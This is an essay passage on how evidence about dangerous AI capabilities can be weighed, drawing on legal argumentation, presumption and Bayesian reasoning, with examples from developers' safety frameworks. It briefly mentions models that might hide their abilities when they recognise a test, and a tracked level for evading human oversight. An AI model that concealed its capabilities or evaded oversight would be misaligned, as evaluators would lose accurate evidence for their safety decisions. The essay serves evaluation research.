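The questions challenge different parts of the argument. If the grader accepted wrong answers, the premise is false, at least when "score" means the share of questions M answered correctly. Bench-Capon and colleagues call an attack on the data undermining, which differs from rebutting and undercutting. If the answers leaked, the premise is still true, but the leak undercuts the step from the premise to the conclusion. The fifth question can lead to a rebuttal, which is evidence against the conclusion, such as the models' low scores on OpenAI's protocol questions.

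Evaluators and critics could agree on a list of questions before the test. The critics could then insist on an answer to each one, but anyone who raised another question later would have to show why it matters. This would also protect the public from a developer that prefers to answer only the easy questions.

The sixth question applies only when evaluators combine results from several tests, and it is the hardest to answer.

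### Rival explanations of a high score

Another way to combine evidence is inference to the best explanation. The evaluator lists the possible explanations of a result, works out what else would be true under each, and looks for observations that would tell them apart. The evaluator then accepts the explanation that best accounts for the evidence, provided it is also good enough in its own right. At least four explanations of a high score are worth checking.

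| Explanation | What evaluators should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The model has the ability | The score holds up on newly written questions and on different tasks that need the same skill |
| The answers leaked into the training data | The score drops sharply on new questions, or the model gives the old answer when a detail that should change it has changed |
| People gave heavy help | Success falls when they stop, and the logs show people making the important choices |
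| The grader was flawed | Specialists who mark the answers again reject many of them, or deliberately wrong answers also pass |

New questions are a good way to test for leaks but a poor way to test for a flawed grader, because the same grader may also accept wrong answers to the new questions. Having specialists re-mark the answers can reveal a flawed grader but is a poor way to detect leaks, because leaked answers are correct. Evaluators therefore need several checks, chosen according to which rival explanations are still plausible.

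*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how developers test for severe risks, includes many checks of this kind. Developers look for test data in the training set, repeat a test with varied prompts, and compare the results of different methods on the same model.

Inference to the best explanation can still go wrong if the evaluators haven't considered the true explanation. For example, a model might do well because it has learned a trick that works on one style of question, not because it has the ability or leaked knowledge. Evaluators who hadn't thought of the trick would correctly reject the other rival explanations, then wrongly conclude that the model has the ability. Testing the ability on a quite different kind of task gives some protection against this.

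#### Stories and arguments

Floris Bex has developed a theory of how investigators can combine explanations with arguments. In his theory, an explanation is a story, which is a sequence of events linked by causes. Arguments from the evidence support or attack particular events and links in the story. Investigators compare competing stories by how much evidence supports each one, how much contradicts it, and how plausible the unsupported parts are.

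In the example, the leak explanation is a story too. Someone posted the test questions online, the developer collected the web page, the model trained on it, and the model then recalled the answers during the test. Evaluators can look for traces of each event. The story would be false if the questions had never left a locked server, or if the developer had collected its training data a month before anyone posted them.

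In the rival story, the model learned from textbooks and papers how laboratory procedures go wrong, worked out the faults in the test questions, and would do the same for a novice who asked. Evaluators may have good evidence for the first two parts and none for the last, and setting out the story lets them see this. They can also check a sequence of events for completeness more easily than a list of scores, because a missing event is easier to notice.

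Dawid and colleagues used a similar idea in the Kercher case. Besides the Wigmore chart, they drew a chain event graph, a diagram of the different ways events might have unfolded. It first branches into four accounts, in which Sollecito's knife caused both wounds, neither wound, only the larger one or only the smaller one. They attached the evidence to each account separately, so a reader can see which findings support one account over another and which fit all four equally well.

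A well-known danger of stories is that a good one can persuade people with little evidence. In *Cooper, R. v* (2022), an English appeal, the court warned that a jury in a circumstantial case may speculate where it ought to draw a firm inference, and may neglect evidence that points the other way. In Bex's theory, arguments guard against both risks. An event with no argument for it is speculation, and an attack on an event stays on the diagram until someone answers it.

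### One ability behind many scores

The main objection to this approach is that AI test results are often not independent. A model that is good at reasoning, remembering facts and following instructions will probably do well on most tests, whatever they are meant to measure, so ten high scores may all reflect the same general skills.

Developers choose some of their tests in a way that makes the results likely to agree. According to the Frontier Model Forum, useful benchmarks for comparing models correlate strongly with broader capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning and general problem-solving. This lets developers infer something about a risky field without testing it exhaustively. For instance, if a model scores consistently lower in biology than an earlier, acceptably safe model, they can reasonably conclude that the new model is unlikely to be more dangerous. But a second benchmark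 adds less evidence the more strongly it correlates with the first.

The Sacco and Vanzetti case contains an example of this redundancy. One prosecution witness, Pelser, identified Sacco as the man he had seen. Another, Wade, would say only that he had seen someone who looked like Sacco. Schum points out that a juror who fully believed Pelser would learn nothing from Wade, because if Sacco was there, then someone who looked like him was there too. Wade's testimony was useful only to the extent that Pelser might be wrong.

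Tests can also share faults. In the earlier example, three tests each gave a false alarm for one in ten models that lacked the ability, and all three did so together for one in 1,000. Now suppose that for 8 per cent of such models a common fault, perhaps a leaked collection containing all three sets of questions, sets off every test. Each test alone can still give a false alarm for one in ten, but all three will now do so together for about 80 models in 1,000 instead of one, so the combined evidence is much less reliable than it seemed.

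Evidence can also be accurate and independent and still fail to single out the right explanation. *Fennell v The Queen* (2019), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned the murder of a woman on an island of about 2,500 people. The prosecution relied on opportunity and motive, among other things, but many people knew that the victim kept large sums of money at home, so that evidence fitted numerous others as well as Fennell. Almost the whole case then rested on two witnesses who claimed to recognise a hammer as one they had lent him. The court thought their evidence "barely admissible", quashed the conviction and entered an acquittal.

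Passing benchmarks that every capable model passes is a little like having had the opportunity to commit a crime. A dangerous model would pass them, but so would a model that is only good at biology exams. The results are still some evidence of danger, because a generally able model is more likely to have any particular ability, including a dangerous one. But these benchmarks should count together as one piece of evidence, and concluding that a model is dangerous also requires something more specific.

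Defenders of the view reply that evaluators should combine kinds of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment that could be used this way. One compares a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks. Another tests for a specific skill whose absence currently holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work. The third simulates a large part of an attack, for instance in an uplift trial. Leaked answers could inflate benchmark scores, and a trial of whether novices can grow cells could mislead because it had too few participants, but neither problem would affect the other assessment.

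The best combinations of evidence also cover different parts of the problem. In the Sacco case, the prosecution claimed that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol. This was not very persuasive alone, because someone else might have fired the gun, but it became much stronger when combined with evidence that Sacco himself had fired it. Schum calls such evidence synergistic. Evidence that a model can find flaws in software and evidence that it can turn known flaws into working attacks may reinforce each other in the same way, because each addresses an obvious doubt about the other.

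Different methods do not guarantee independence, though. The same team may write the prompts for every test, or assume the same mistaken threat model throughout. Dawid and colleagues treated several experts' opinions about the knife as independent given the facts, but warned that this might be unreasonable if the experts had conferred. The same warning applies to an outside evaluator who reads the developer's results before writing its own report. Evaluators who claim convergence should therefore be able to say how each piece of evidence might mislead them and why the others would not mislead for the same reason. If they can, and if at least some of the evidence is specific to the dangerous task, the courtroom analogy seems sound.

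### Generalisations nobody states

Every method described above depends on generalisations, but people seldom state them, so a prejudice or a guess can enter an argument unnoticed. Walton and colleagues call defeasible arguments in general "necessary but dangerous", a phrase they borrow from Anderson, Schum and the legal scholar William Twining. We cannot reason about particular cases without relying on generalisations about what usually happens, and these may be false.

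Twining's remedy is to write the generalisation down so that others can challenge it. The Kercher trial shows why this helps. A police inspector falsely told Knox, who was in prison, that investigators had found blood on Sollecito's knife. She told her mother that this worried her. According to Dawid and colleagues, the court treated her worry as evidence that the knife might have been the murder weapon. That inference needs a generalisation like "people usually worry about such news only if they know it is true", which is hard to take seriously once written down, because an innocent prisoner would also have good reason to worry.

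Both sides of arguments about AI make similar assumptions. Someone alarmed by a high troubleshooting score may be assuming that anyone who can explain a procedure can teach it, while someone who dismisses the score may be assuming that nobody can put practical skill into words. Biologists trained at the bench might find the second assumption obvious, and software engineers might be more inclined to the first. Neither group can settle the question from its own experience, because that experience is mostly with people.

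Anderson and Twining also urge analysts to declare their standpoint, meaning their role, their purpose and the stage at which they are working. Schum reports their argument that standpoint strongly influences which evidence and arguments an analyst comes up with. A developer's safety team a week before a release and an academic critic a year later will probably think of different rival explanations, even if both are honest.

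The generalisation also has to be worded precisely enough to test. "Models that do well on biology tests are usually dangerous" is too vague. Researchers could test "Novices who can consult a model with this score usually complete this procedure more often than novices who cannot", because it specifies the people, the task and the comparison.

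## The view that a capability should be presumed until it is ruled out

Building a case from several independent kinds of evidence takes time, and a developer usually has to choose its safeguards before the case is complete. The developer can instead treat the model as dangerous by default once specific warning signs appear, and apply stronger safeguards until it can show that the model lacks the capability.

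The main argument for presuming a capability is that a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of the model or undo an attack. The presumption also leaves the job of ruling the capability out to the developer, who is best able to do it. The developer has the model, the full test results and the staff who ran the tests, while an outsider who suspects a danger may have only a published summary.

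### Walton's theory of presumption

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who helped compile the argumentation schemes, spent much of his career on reasoning of this kind. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (Blair, 1998) summarises his theory, in which a presumption lies between an assertion and an assumption. Someone who asserts a claim has to support it if challenged, while someone who assumes it for the sake of argument does not. Someone who presumes a claim asks the other side to accept it without the usual proof, and anyone who denies it then has to rebut it.

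Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, breaks a presumption into a fact, a rule and a conclusion. One of his examples comes from England's Theft Act. If the prosecution proves that the accused was carrying tools made for burglary, the Act counts this as evidence that he meant to use them for burglary. The accused can offer evidence of an innocent use, but if he offers none, the conclusion stands.

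A presumption, like other defeasible arguments, uses a fact and a rule to reach a conclusion. According to Walton, it differs from the others because the evidence alone is too weak to prove the conclusion. People accept the rule anyway for a practical reason, such as letting a trial or an investigation go forward. For an AI model, the fact might be a sharp rise in scores on proxy tasks for weapons work. The rule would be that a model with such scores gets stronger safeguards unless its developer shows that it falls well short of the threshold.

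Walton borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullman-Margalit, who wrote that the conclusion of such an inference is that "a certain fact is presumed", not a "presumed fact". A company that presumes its model can help build a weapon has decided how to act without learning anything new about the model.

Walton gives an example of a presumption from a flight home from Chicago. After some turbulence had passed, the pilot told passengers to fasten their seat belts again. He said he had no evidence of more turbulence but thought it better to err on the side of safety. Passengers might be injured without the warning, and would be only slightly inconvenienced if it proved needless. Walton concedes that weighing each outcome by its probability might have favoured saying nothing, but he thinks the possibility of error shifted the burden of proof in favour of safety.

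The method is attractive because the pilot could act without knowing the probability of turbulence. This is also a weakness, because turbulence is always possible and the rule gives no basis for deciding when passengers may get up. In Walton's story the pilot soon let them unfasten their belts, so he must have had another reason to think the danger had passed.

### Arguing from a lack of evidence

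Logicians traditionally treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Walton argues that such reasoning is often sound. For instance, historians believe the Romans did not award military decorations to dead soldiers, because they have found no case on tombstones or in accounts of campaigns. Such awards would probably appear there, so their absence is evidence against the practice, although one new tombstone could overturn the conclusion.

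Walton contrasts this with a television interview in which Glenn Beck asked Keith Ellison, the first Muslim elected to the United States Congress, to prove that he was not working with the country's enemies. Beck offered no evidence that he was. Ellison could hardly have disproved it, since a real spy would hide the traces. Walton thinks the reasonable response to such a demand is to ask the accuser for evidence.

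It is the same fallacy to argue that a model can help build a weapon because nobody has shown that it cannot. Defenders of the presumption avoid this fallacy in two ways. They require a warning sign before the presumption applies, since otherwise it would apply to a spelling checker as much as to the most advanced model. They also conclude only that the developer should act as though the model had the capability.

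A developer also argues from a lack of evidence if it clears its model because testers looked for the ability and did not find it. Walton's comparison of two missing men shows when a lack of evidence is enough. One man vanishes from an ordinary life in a city, and the law declares him dead after a fixed number of years. His death is only a presumption, because he could easily be alive. The other man disappears in mountains so cold that nobody lost there has survived a week. Walton argues that in this case the absence of any sign of life is itself evidence of death, though he admits that the point is controversial.

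To rule out a capability, a developer needs evidence like that in the mountain case, from tests that a model with the capability would very probably have passed. If such a model could easily have failed the tests, a failure is about as informative as the silence of the man from the city.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic requires these protections for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that Opus 4 could do this.

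According to Anthropic, its safety policy already required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and for any model not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. When tests left real doubt, the policy therefore treated the model as if it had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the results that left this doubt. Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, and was better at using tools. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also describes long virology tasks and trials that measured how much the model helped people plan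 to acquire a biological weapon.

These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, since they came from several methods and some were specific to the danger. But they do not fully explain the decision. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start improving them. The ASL-3 label on Opus 4 therefore partly reflects a plan made before the final results.

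The presumption also had limits. Anthropic tested a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, which improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter protections of ASL-4.

### Precautions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology as a precaution. High is a level in OpenAI's safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, treating it as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic said that month that its threshold for AI research was becoming hard to rule out, so the difficulty had appeared in three different fields within a year.

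Google reported several such doubts at once in October 2026, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report on his Substack, thezvi, quotes its summary. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three levels:

- **Cyber Uplift Level 1**, at which a model could significantly help people attempting high-impact cyberattacks.
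- **CBRN Uplift Level 1**, for biological information, at which a model could provide information with the potential for severe harm.
- **Stealth and Situational Awareness**, at which a model could undermine or evade human oversight unless the developer took further measures.

Google calls the cyber and biological levels Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one of them may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. The stealth level is a Tracked Capability Level, a category Google added in April 2026.

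Google's statement is weaker than Anthropic's about Opus 4 because Google used the word "approaching." Google's concern could be correct even if Argon reaches none of the three levels. Google added safeguards anyway, consistent with a policy update in which Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies them before a model reaches a critical level.

Google was less doubtful about AI research and development. The same report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of this work, although AI was automating some parts of it.

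### Three verdicts that sound alike

Developers use three phrases in these announcements that are easy to confuse.

| Verdict | What the developer is claiming | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets the threshold" | The model has the capability | OpenAI on Astra's cyber capability, September 2026 |
| "Treated as meeting it" | The stronger safeguards apply, whether or not the model has the capability | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
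| "Cannot be ruled out" | The evidence is too weak to show that the model lacks the capability | Anthropic on Opus 4, May 2025 |

A single model can receive more than one of these verdicts. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, so it treated the model as though it did. It would be wrong to say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold or that Anthropic had found it safe. A verdict can also change, as when OpenAI moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in under a month.

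Readers can learn little from a developer's statement that a capability "cannot be ruled out" unless the developer also describes its tests. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say this about every one of its models. The statement is more worrying when the developer has seriously tried to rule the capability out.

The phrase "treated as meeting it" has a different problem, which is that it does not show how strong the grounds were. Walton described presumptive reasoning as inherently tentative, but Blair objects that some presumptions are very strong. If a specialist who has examined a patient's knee prescribes a standard painkiller, and nothing suggests that it would harm this patient, there is little reason to doubt that the patient should take it. A precautionary label on a model could likewise be based on anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty, so a developer that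 uses one should say how strong its grounds are.

### Whether asking a question shifts the burden

In Walton's original account, a critic who asks one of the critical questions attached to an argument passes the burden of proof back to whoever made it. The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that many of these questions only help people notice possible weaknesses. If someone sees bear tracks in the snow and concludes that a bear has passed, a critic might ask whether anything else would better explain the tracks. On Pinto's view, the critic has to name a better explanation before the other person owes a reply. Kock (2007) reports this objection in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* and partly agrees with it.

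Walton later accepted that the answer may differ from one question to another. Walton and Godden's *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* lists the connection between critical questions and the burden of proof as one of the field's unsolved problems.

Pinto's objection implies that merely asking a question can neither establish nor lift a presumption that an AI model is dangerous. A critic who asks whether a model might be hiding its ability would need some sign of it, such as different behaviour when the model recognises a test. A developer who asks whether the answers to an alarming test had leaked would have to look for them in the training data and report what it found.

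A defender of the presumption can accept all this and reply that a safety policy is more like the Theft Act than like a conversation. It specifies in advance which facts trigger the presumption, so nobody has to settle afterwards whose turn it is to supply evidence. This is a good reply for policies that define the trigger clearly. But whether a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold is less clear than whether someone was carrying burglar's tools, and a company that applies such a phrase to its own model has some room to choose the answer.

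### A presumption that nothing could rebut

If no evidence could lift the presumption, presuming the capability would not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. In a hypothetical group of ten models, three have a dangerous capability. If a developer presumes it in all ten, each has a three in ten chance of being dangerous, the same as before testing. If good tests clear four of the seven harmless models, six remain under the presumption, and half of those are dangerous.

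A rule that applies to every model might still be worth having. Wearing a seat belt on every journey prevents injuries, though it isn't evidence that any particular road is dangerous. The objection is to treating the precaution as evidence that a model has the capability.

Anthropic allowed for withdrawing its presumption about Opus 4, saying that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. But no developer, including Anthropic with Opus 4, appears to have publicly withdrawn such a presumption so far.

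There are practical reasons for the lack of withdrawals. Anthropic observes that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. By the time the developer has the evidence, it may have moved on to another model. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the release of another Google model in November, a month after Google reported its doubts about Argon. A company that expects each model to be more capable than the last gains little by clearing an old one, especially when it has already built the safeguards. The lack of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that the presumptions were right, since developers may have stopped checking.

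The developer also decides whether the rebuttal succeeds. Walton describes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's model of debate, which has a proponent, an opponent and a neutral person who decides the outcome. A developer that tests its own model may fill all three roles. frontierrisk makes the related complaint that Google's framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

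Developers could make the presumption more realistic to rebut by stating, before release, what result would be enough. For example, a company might commit to an uplift trial of a stated size and say how small the gain must be for the presumption to be lifted. Outsiders could then see whether it ran the trial as promised and applied the threshold it had set.

### What precaution costs legitimate users

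Anthropic's main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers. These are separate models that check users' questions and Opus 4's answers, and block dangerous biological material. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some legitimate work. A vaccine researcher may lose a useful answer because of a capability that Opus 4 might not have. Hugging Face staff faced a similar problem during the July 2026 attack, when they had to turn to open models, although the danger in that case was real.

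The company tried to limit the effect on users. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and organisations that passed a vetting process could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Other parts of ASL-3 hardly affect users, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal the model's weights. How much a mistaken presumption harms the public therefore depends heavily on which safeguards come with it.

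Kock makes a more fundamental criticism, that Walton's theory treats an argument about what to do as either establishing its conclusion or failing because something is wrong with it. In practical decisions there are often good reasons on both sides, and neither side has to refute the other. The vaccine researcher may accept all of Anthropic's test results and still object to losing the answers. If only a rebuttal can lift the presumption, her objection does not count, however much valuable research the safeguards prevent.

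Kock also thinks this way of arguing makes people less honest. Politicians often refuse to concede any point, as though one concession would commit them to their opponent's whole proposal. A developer whose policy imposed every restriction at the first warning sign would have a similar reason to play down the sign, or not to look hard for it.

Developers can partly answer Kock by matching the safeguards to the evidence. A weak warning sign might justify closer monitoring and better protection of the weights, and a developer could hold off on blocking users' requests until the signs were stronger. But the developer would need some idea of how likely the danger is to decide how much precaution a sign justifies, and presuming that the capability exists doesn't provide that estimate.

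## The view that the answer should be a probability

Some people think evaluators should report the probability that a model has a capability, instead of a verdict that it does or doesn't. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated the same proposal for trials, where it is called legal probabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), it remains a minority view among legal scholars.

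One argument for giving a probability is that it shows how strong the evidence is, which a verdict usually doesn't. If a company calls a capability "established" once it is more likely than not, models with a 51 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of having it get the same label. The right response also depends on the stakes. A 5 per cent chance that a model can help make a pandemic weapon may justify strict safeguards, while the same chance that it can write convincing spam probably doesn't. The word "established" doesn't show how strong the evidence is or how bad the company thinks a mistake would be. A probability gives only the strength of the evidence, so other people can apply their own view of how bad a mistake would be when they decide when to act.

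Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of capability thresholds in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They argue that because nobody has measured the risk, nobody can tell how much the required safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

On this view, the probability that a model has a capability is a degree of belief, which should reflect the evidence available. It can fall between 0 and 1 even though the model either has the capability or lacks it. Legal probabilists give the same reply to the objection that a person either committed a past crime or didn't, so the only correct probabilities are 1 and 0.

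### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule describes how a new result should change a degree of belief. In its simplest form,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds that the model has the capability before the result is known, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the result from a model with the capability, divided by the probability of getting it from a model without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Rebutting evidence therefore has a ratio below 1, while an undercutting defeater moves the ratio of existing evidence towards 1.

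In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model has a dangerous capability, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three tests then give alarming results with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 5. If the results are independent, given that the model has the capability or given that it lacks it, the evaluator can multiply the ratios:

1/9 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/9.

These are odds of nearly 7 to 1, or a probability of about 87 per cent.

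Now suppose that the tests largely measure one general ability and together give a ratio of only 8. The posterior odds are then 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent. Each result alone is still as strong evidence as before, but multiplying all three ratios would count much of the same evidence more than once.

Courts have made the mistake of treating related facts as independent. In the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of six features and got 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because features such as a beard and a moustache were not independent. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million. Squaring the figure ignored genes or surroundings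 that might have put both children at risk. Clark was convicted, but won on appeal.

The same error can make a model look too safe. Three low scores provide little more reassurance than one if the evaluators used the same poor prompt in every test.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which facts depend on which. Each fact has a node, and arrows connect the nodes without forming a loop. Each node also has a table, which gives the probability of each of its possible values for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows pointing to it. An arrow may or may not represent a cause. In one standard example, two security cameras point at the same spot. If the first records someone who looks like the defendant but isn't, the second probably will too, so the network has an arrow from the first recording to the second.

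The invented example needs an arrow from the dangerous capability to general ability, and one from general ability to each test. Suppose every model with the capability has strong general ability, and so do one in eight models without it. Models with strong general ability always get an alarming score on all three tests. Other models get one about 14 per cent of the time on the first test, 24 per cent on the second and 9 per cent on the third. The separate likelihood ratios are then about 4, 3 and 5, but the joint ratio for all three alarming scores is just under 8.

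More tests of this kind could never raise it above 8, the value it would have if the evaluator knew for certain that the model had strong general ability. To raise it further, the evaluator needs a test on which dangerous models do better than harmless models with equal general ability.

These networks are hard to build well. Leaving out an arrow between two variables is a claim that neither depends directly on the other, and that claim can be wrong, just as a number in a table can. Dawid and colleagues explain that a table's size is the product of the numbers of values its variables can take, so tables grow quickly as variables are added. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of its parents' values.

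A network can also give a badly wrong answer if important evidence is missing. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built one for the Clark case. The prosecution's evidence raised the probability of guilt from about 8 to 70 per cent, but later-discovered evidence that the first son had been ill lowered it to less than half a per cent.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used Bayesian networks to infer separate abilities from an agent's pattern of successes and failures. If an AI agent fails to find a hidden reward, it may have forgotten where the reward was, navigated badly, or not understood that hidden objects still exist. Success on other tasks that need memory and navigation makes the third explanation more likely.

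They applied the method to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks in a simulated arena. They used each reward's size, distance and position to infer how well each agent could see and navigate. The network multiplied performance on these two skills, because an agent that cannot see gains nothing from good navigation. If one skill can make up for another, the network's builder should add them instead. This approach could help evaluators separate specific skills from general ability, but the demands of a virology question are much harder to measure than the distance to a reward.

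### How tests fall behind

Probability can also describe how well a set of tests keeps up with improving models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and order the tests along it. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected. If a model's true level is T, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is

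F(x) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from x to T.

The estimate stays at or below x only if every test between x and T misses the danger. The more sensitive those tests are, the less likely this is.

Bova and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high and, on average, underestimates the danger. If the sensitivity is a constant k, this bias settles at about 1/k as models become more dangerous.

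Delay arises because a model may pass a threshold some time before any test above the threshold detects it. In one illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. The weaker of two sets of tests misses the crossing slightly less than 10 per cent of the time, and when it detects the crossing, it is 1.5 steps late on average. The other set, which is four times as sensitive, is half a step late. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40 per cent of the time.

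Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests near the current estimate as well as on tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current estimate fall further behind as models improve, but they may not see models approaching a distant threshold if they test only around it.

These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They found it difficult to infer the sensitivity of evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models. Their formula also treats misses at different levels as independent. A fault that affected every test, such as poor elicitation, would make a missed crossing more likely than the formula implies. Because the model excludes false alarms, it cannot help anyone decide whether to believe an alarming result.

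### The gatecrasher

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published two well-known objections to legal probabilism in 1977. In the first, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. Any given spectator is 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against a spectator on this figure alone.

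Suppose, similarly, that six of the last ten AI models trained with a certain amount of computing power had a dangerous capability. The probability that a new model trained with the same amount has it might then start at 60 per cent, but it would be odd to announce that the model "meets the threshold" before testing it.

Some probabilists answer Cohen by rejecting the intuition. They point out that eyewitnesses are often wrong too, and that all evidence relies on comparing a person with others. David Kaye argues instead that having no evidence except a statistic is suspicious, and that a court should lower the probability because of it. This reply is weak in the rodeo case, where no better evidence exists. Others say that the organisers could use the statistic against any spectator, whether they had paid or not, so the statistic's likelihood ratio is 1. Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio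 is well above 1 under plausible assumptions.

Kaye's reply works better for AI, because a developer can usually test its model and so has no good excuse for relying on a statistic about other models. A probabilist can also report the 60 per cent without making a finding, and treat it as a reason to test the model carefully. The rodeo example seems to count most against the rule that any probability above a fixed threshold is enough for a finding.

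### Two claims at 70 per cent

Cohen's other objection concerns claims with several parts. Suppose evaluators think it 70 per cent likely that a model can diagnose a failed experiment, and 70 per cent likely that a novice could carry out the correction. Each claim is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the probability that both are true is only

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Courts arguably treat a case as proved once each part is proved, and probability theory does not allow this.

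Edward Cheng replies that a court should compare the whole claim with each alternative separately. Here, the whole claim, at 49 per cent, is more likely than only the first part being true (21 per cent), only the second being true (21 per cent) or neither being true (9 per cent). Rafal Urbaniak objects that the alternatives add up to 51 per cent. Other probabilists would assess the whole claim directly on all the evidence, without assuming that its parts are independent. For example, if novices could carry out 90 per cent of the corrections in cases where the model could make the diagnosis, the combined figure would be 63 per cent.

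For decisions about AI, it seems right to combine the probabilities of the parts, and the courts' practice of judging each part separately seems a poor guide. An evaluator who found each part 70 per cent likely and declared the danger established would overstate how likely it is, because the parts are usually less likely to all be true than any one of them is.

### Where the prior comes from

The invented example began with a prior of 10 per cent, but real evaluators have to estimate one. They might use the share of earlier models that had the capability, but that share could differ depending on whether they count all recent models, those from the same company, or those with similar scores. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is especially difficult for a new model that is more capable than every earlier one, since no group of past models closely resembles it.

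Probabilists often reply with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of priors. In *State v. Boyd*, an American paternity case from 1983, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes. With evidence this strong, any prior above about 0.8 per cent gives a probability of at least 90 per cent that the man is the father, so the exact prior hardly matters.

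The evidence in the invented example is much weaker, and the prior matters a great deal.

| Prior | Posterior if the results are independent (ratio 60) | Posterior if they overlap (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 14% |
| 10% | 87% | 47% |
| 30% | 96% | 77% |

Evaluators who disagree about both the prior and the overlap could reasonably report any probability from 14 to 96 per cent from the same three results. The analysis identifies the assumptions they disagree about but does not settle which are right.

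### False precision

A figure like 47 per cent can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how a model's benchmark scores would change the risk from one type of attack. The experts estimated the number of attackers, how often each would attack, the chance of success and the damage. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Disagreement was therefore greatest for the most capable models, for which a reliable number would be most useful.

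Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. This is a fair reason to use numbers in research, but it gives little help to a company that must decide next week.

Another common objection is that a numerical standard treats nearly identical cases differently when they fall on either side of a line. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* argues that almost any standard has sharp cut-offs. A small difference in the evidence can also make an unreasonable doubt reasonable, and probability only makes the cut-off explicit. This answers the objection, but evaluators still need to report a range when they cannot defend a single figure.

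### What arguments add to a number

Two evaluators can both report a probability of 50 per cent when one has run no tests and the other has run twenty with conflicting results. The first should start testing and the second should find out why the results conflict, but nobody could work out which to do from the probability alone. Those who favour probabilities can partly solve this problem by also reporting how much one more result would change the probability.

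An argument also gives critics something specific to challenge, which a bare figure of 87 per cent does not. If the answers to a test leaked, a Wigmore chart shows which step the leak undermines and what else depends on that step. Critical questions help to settle who has to check for a leak.

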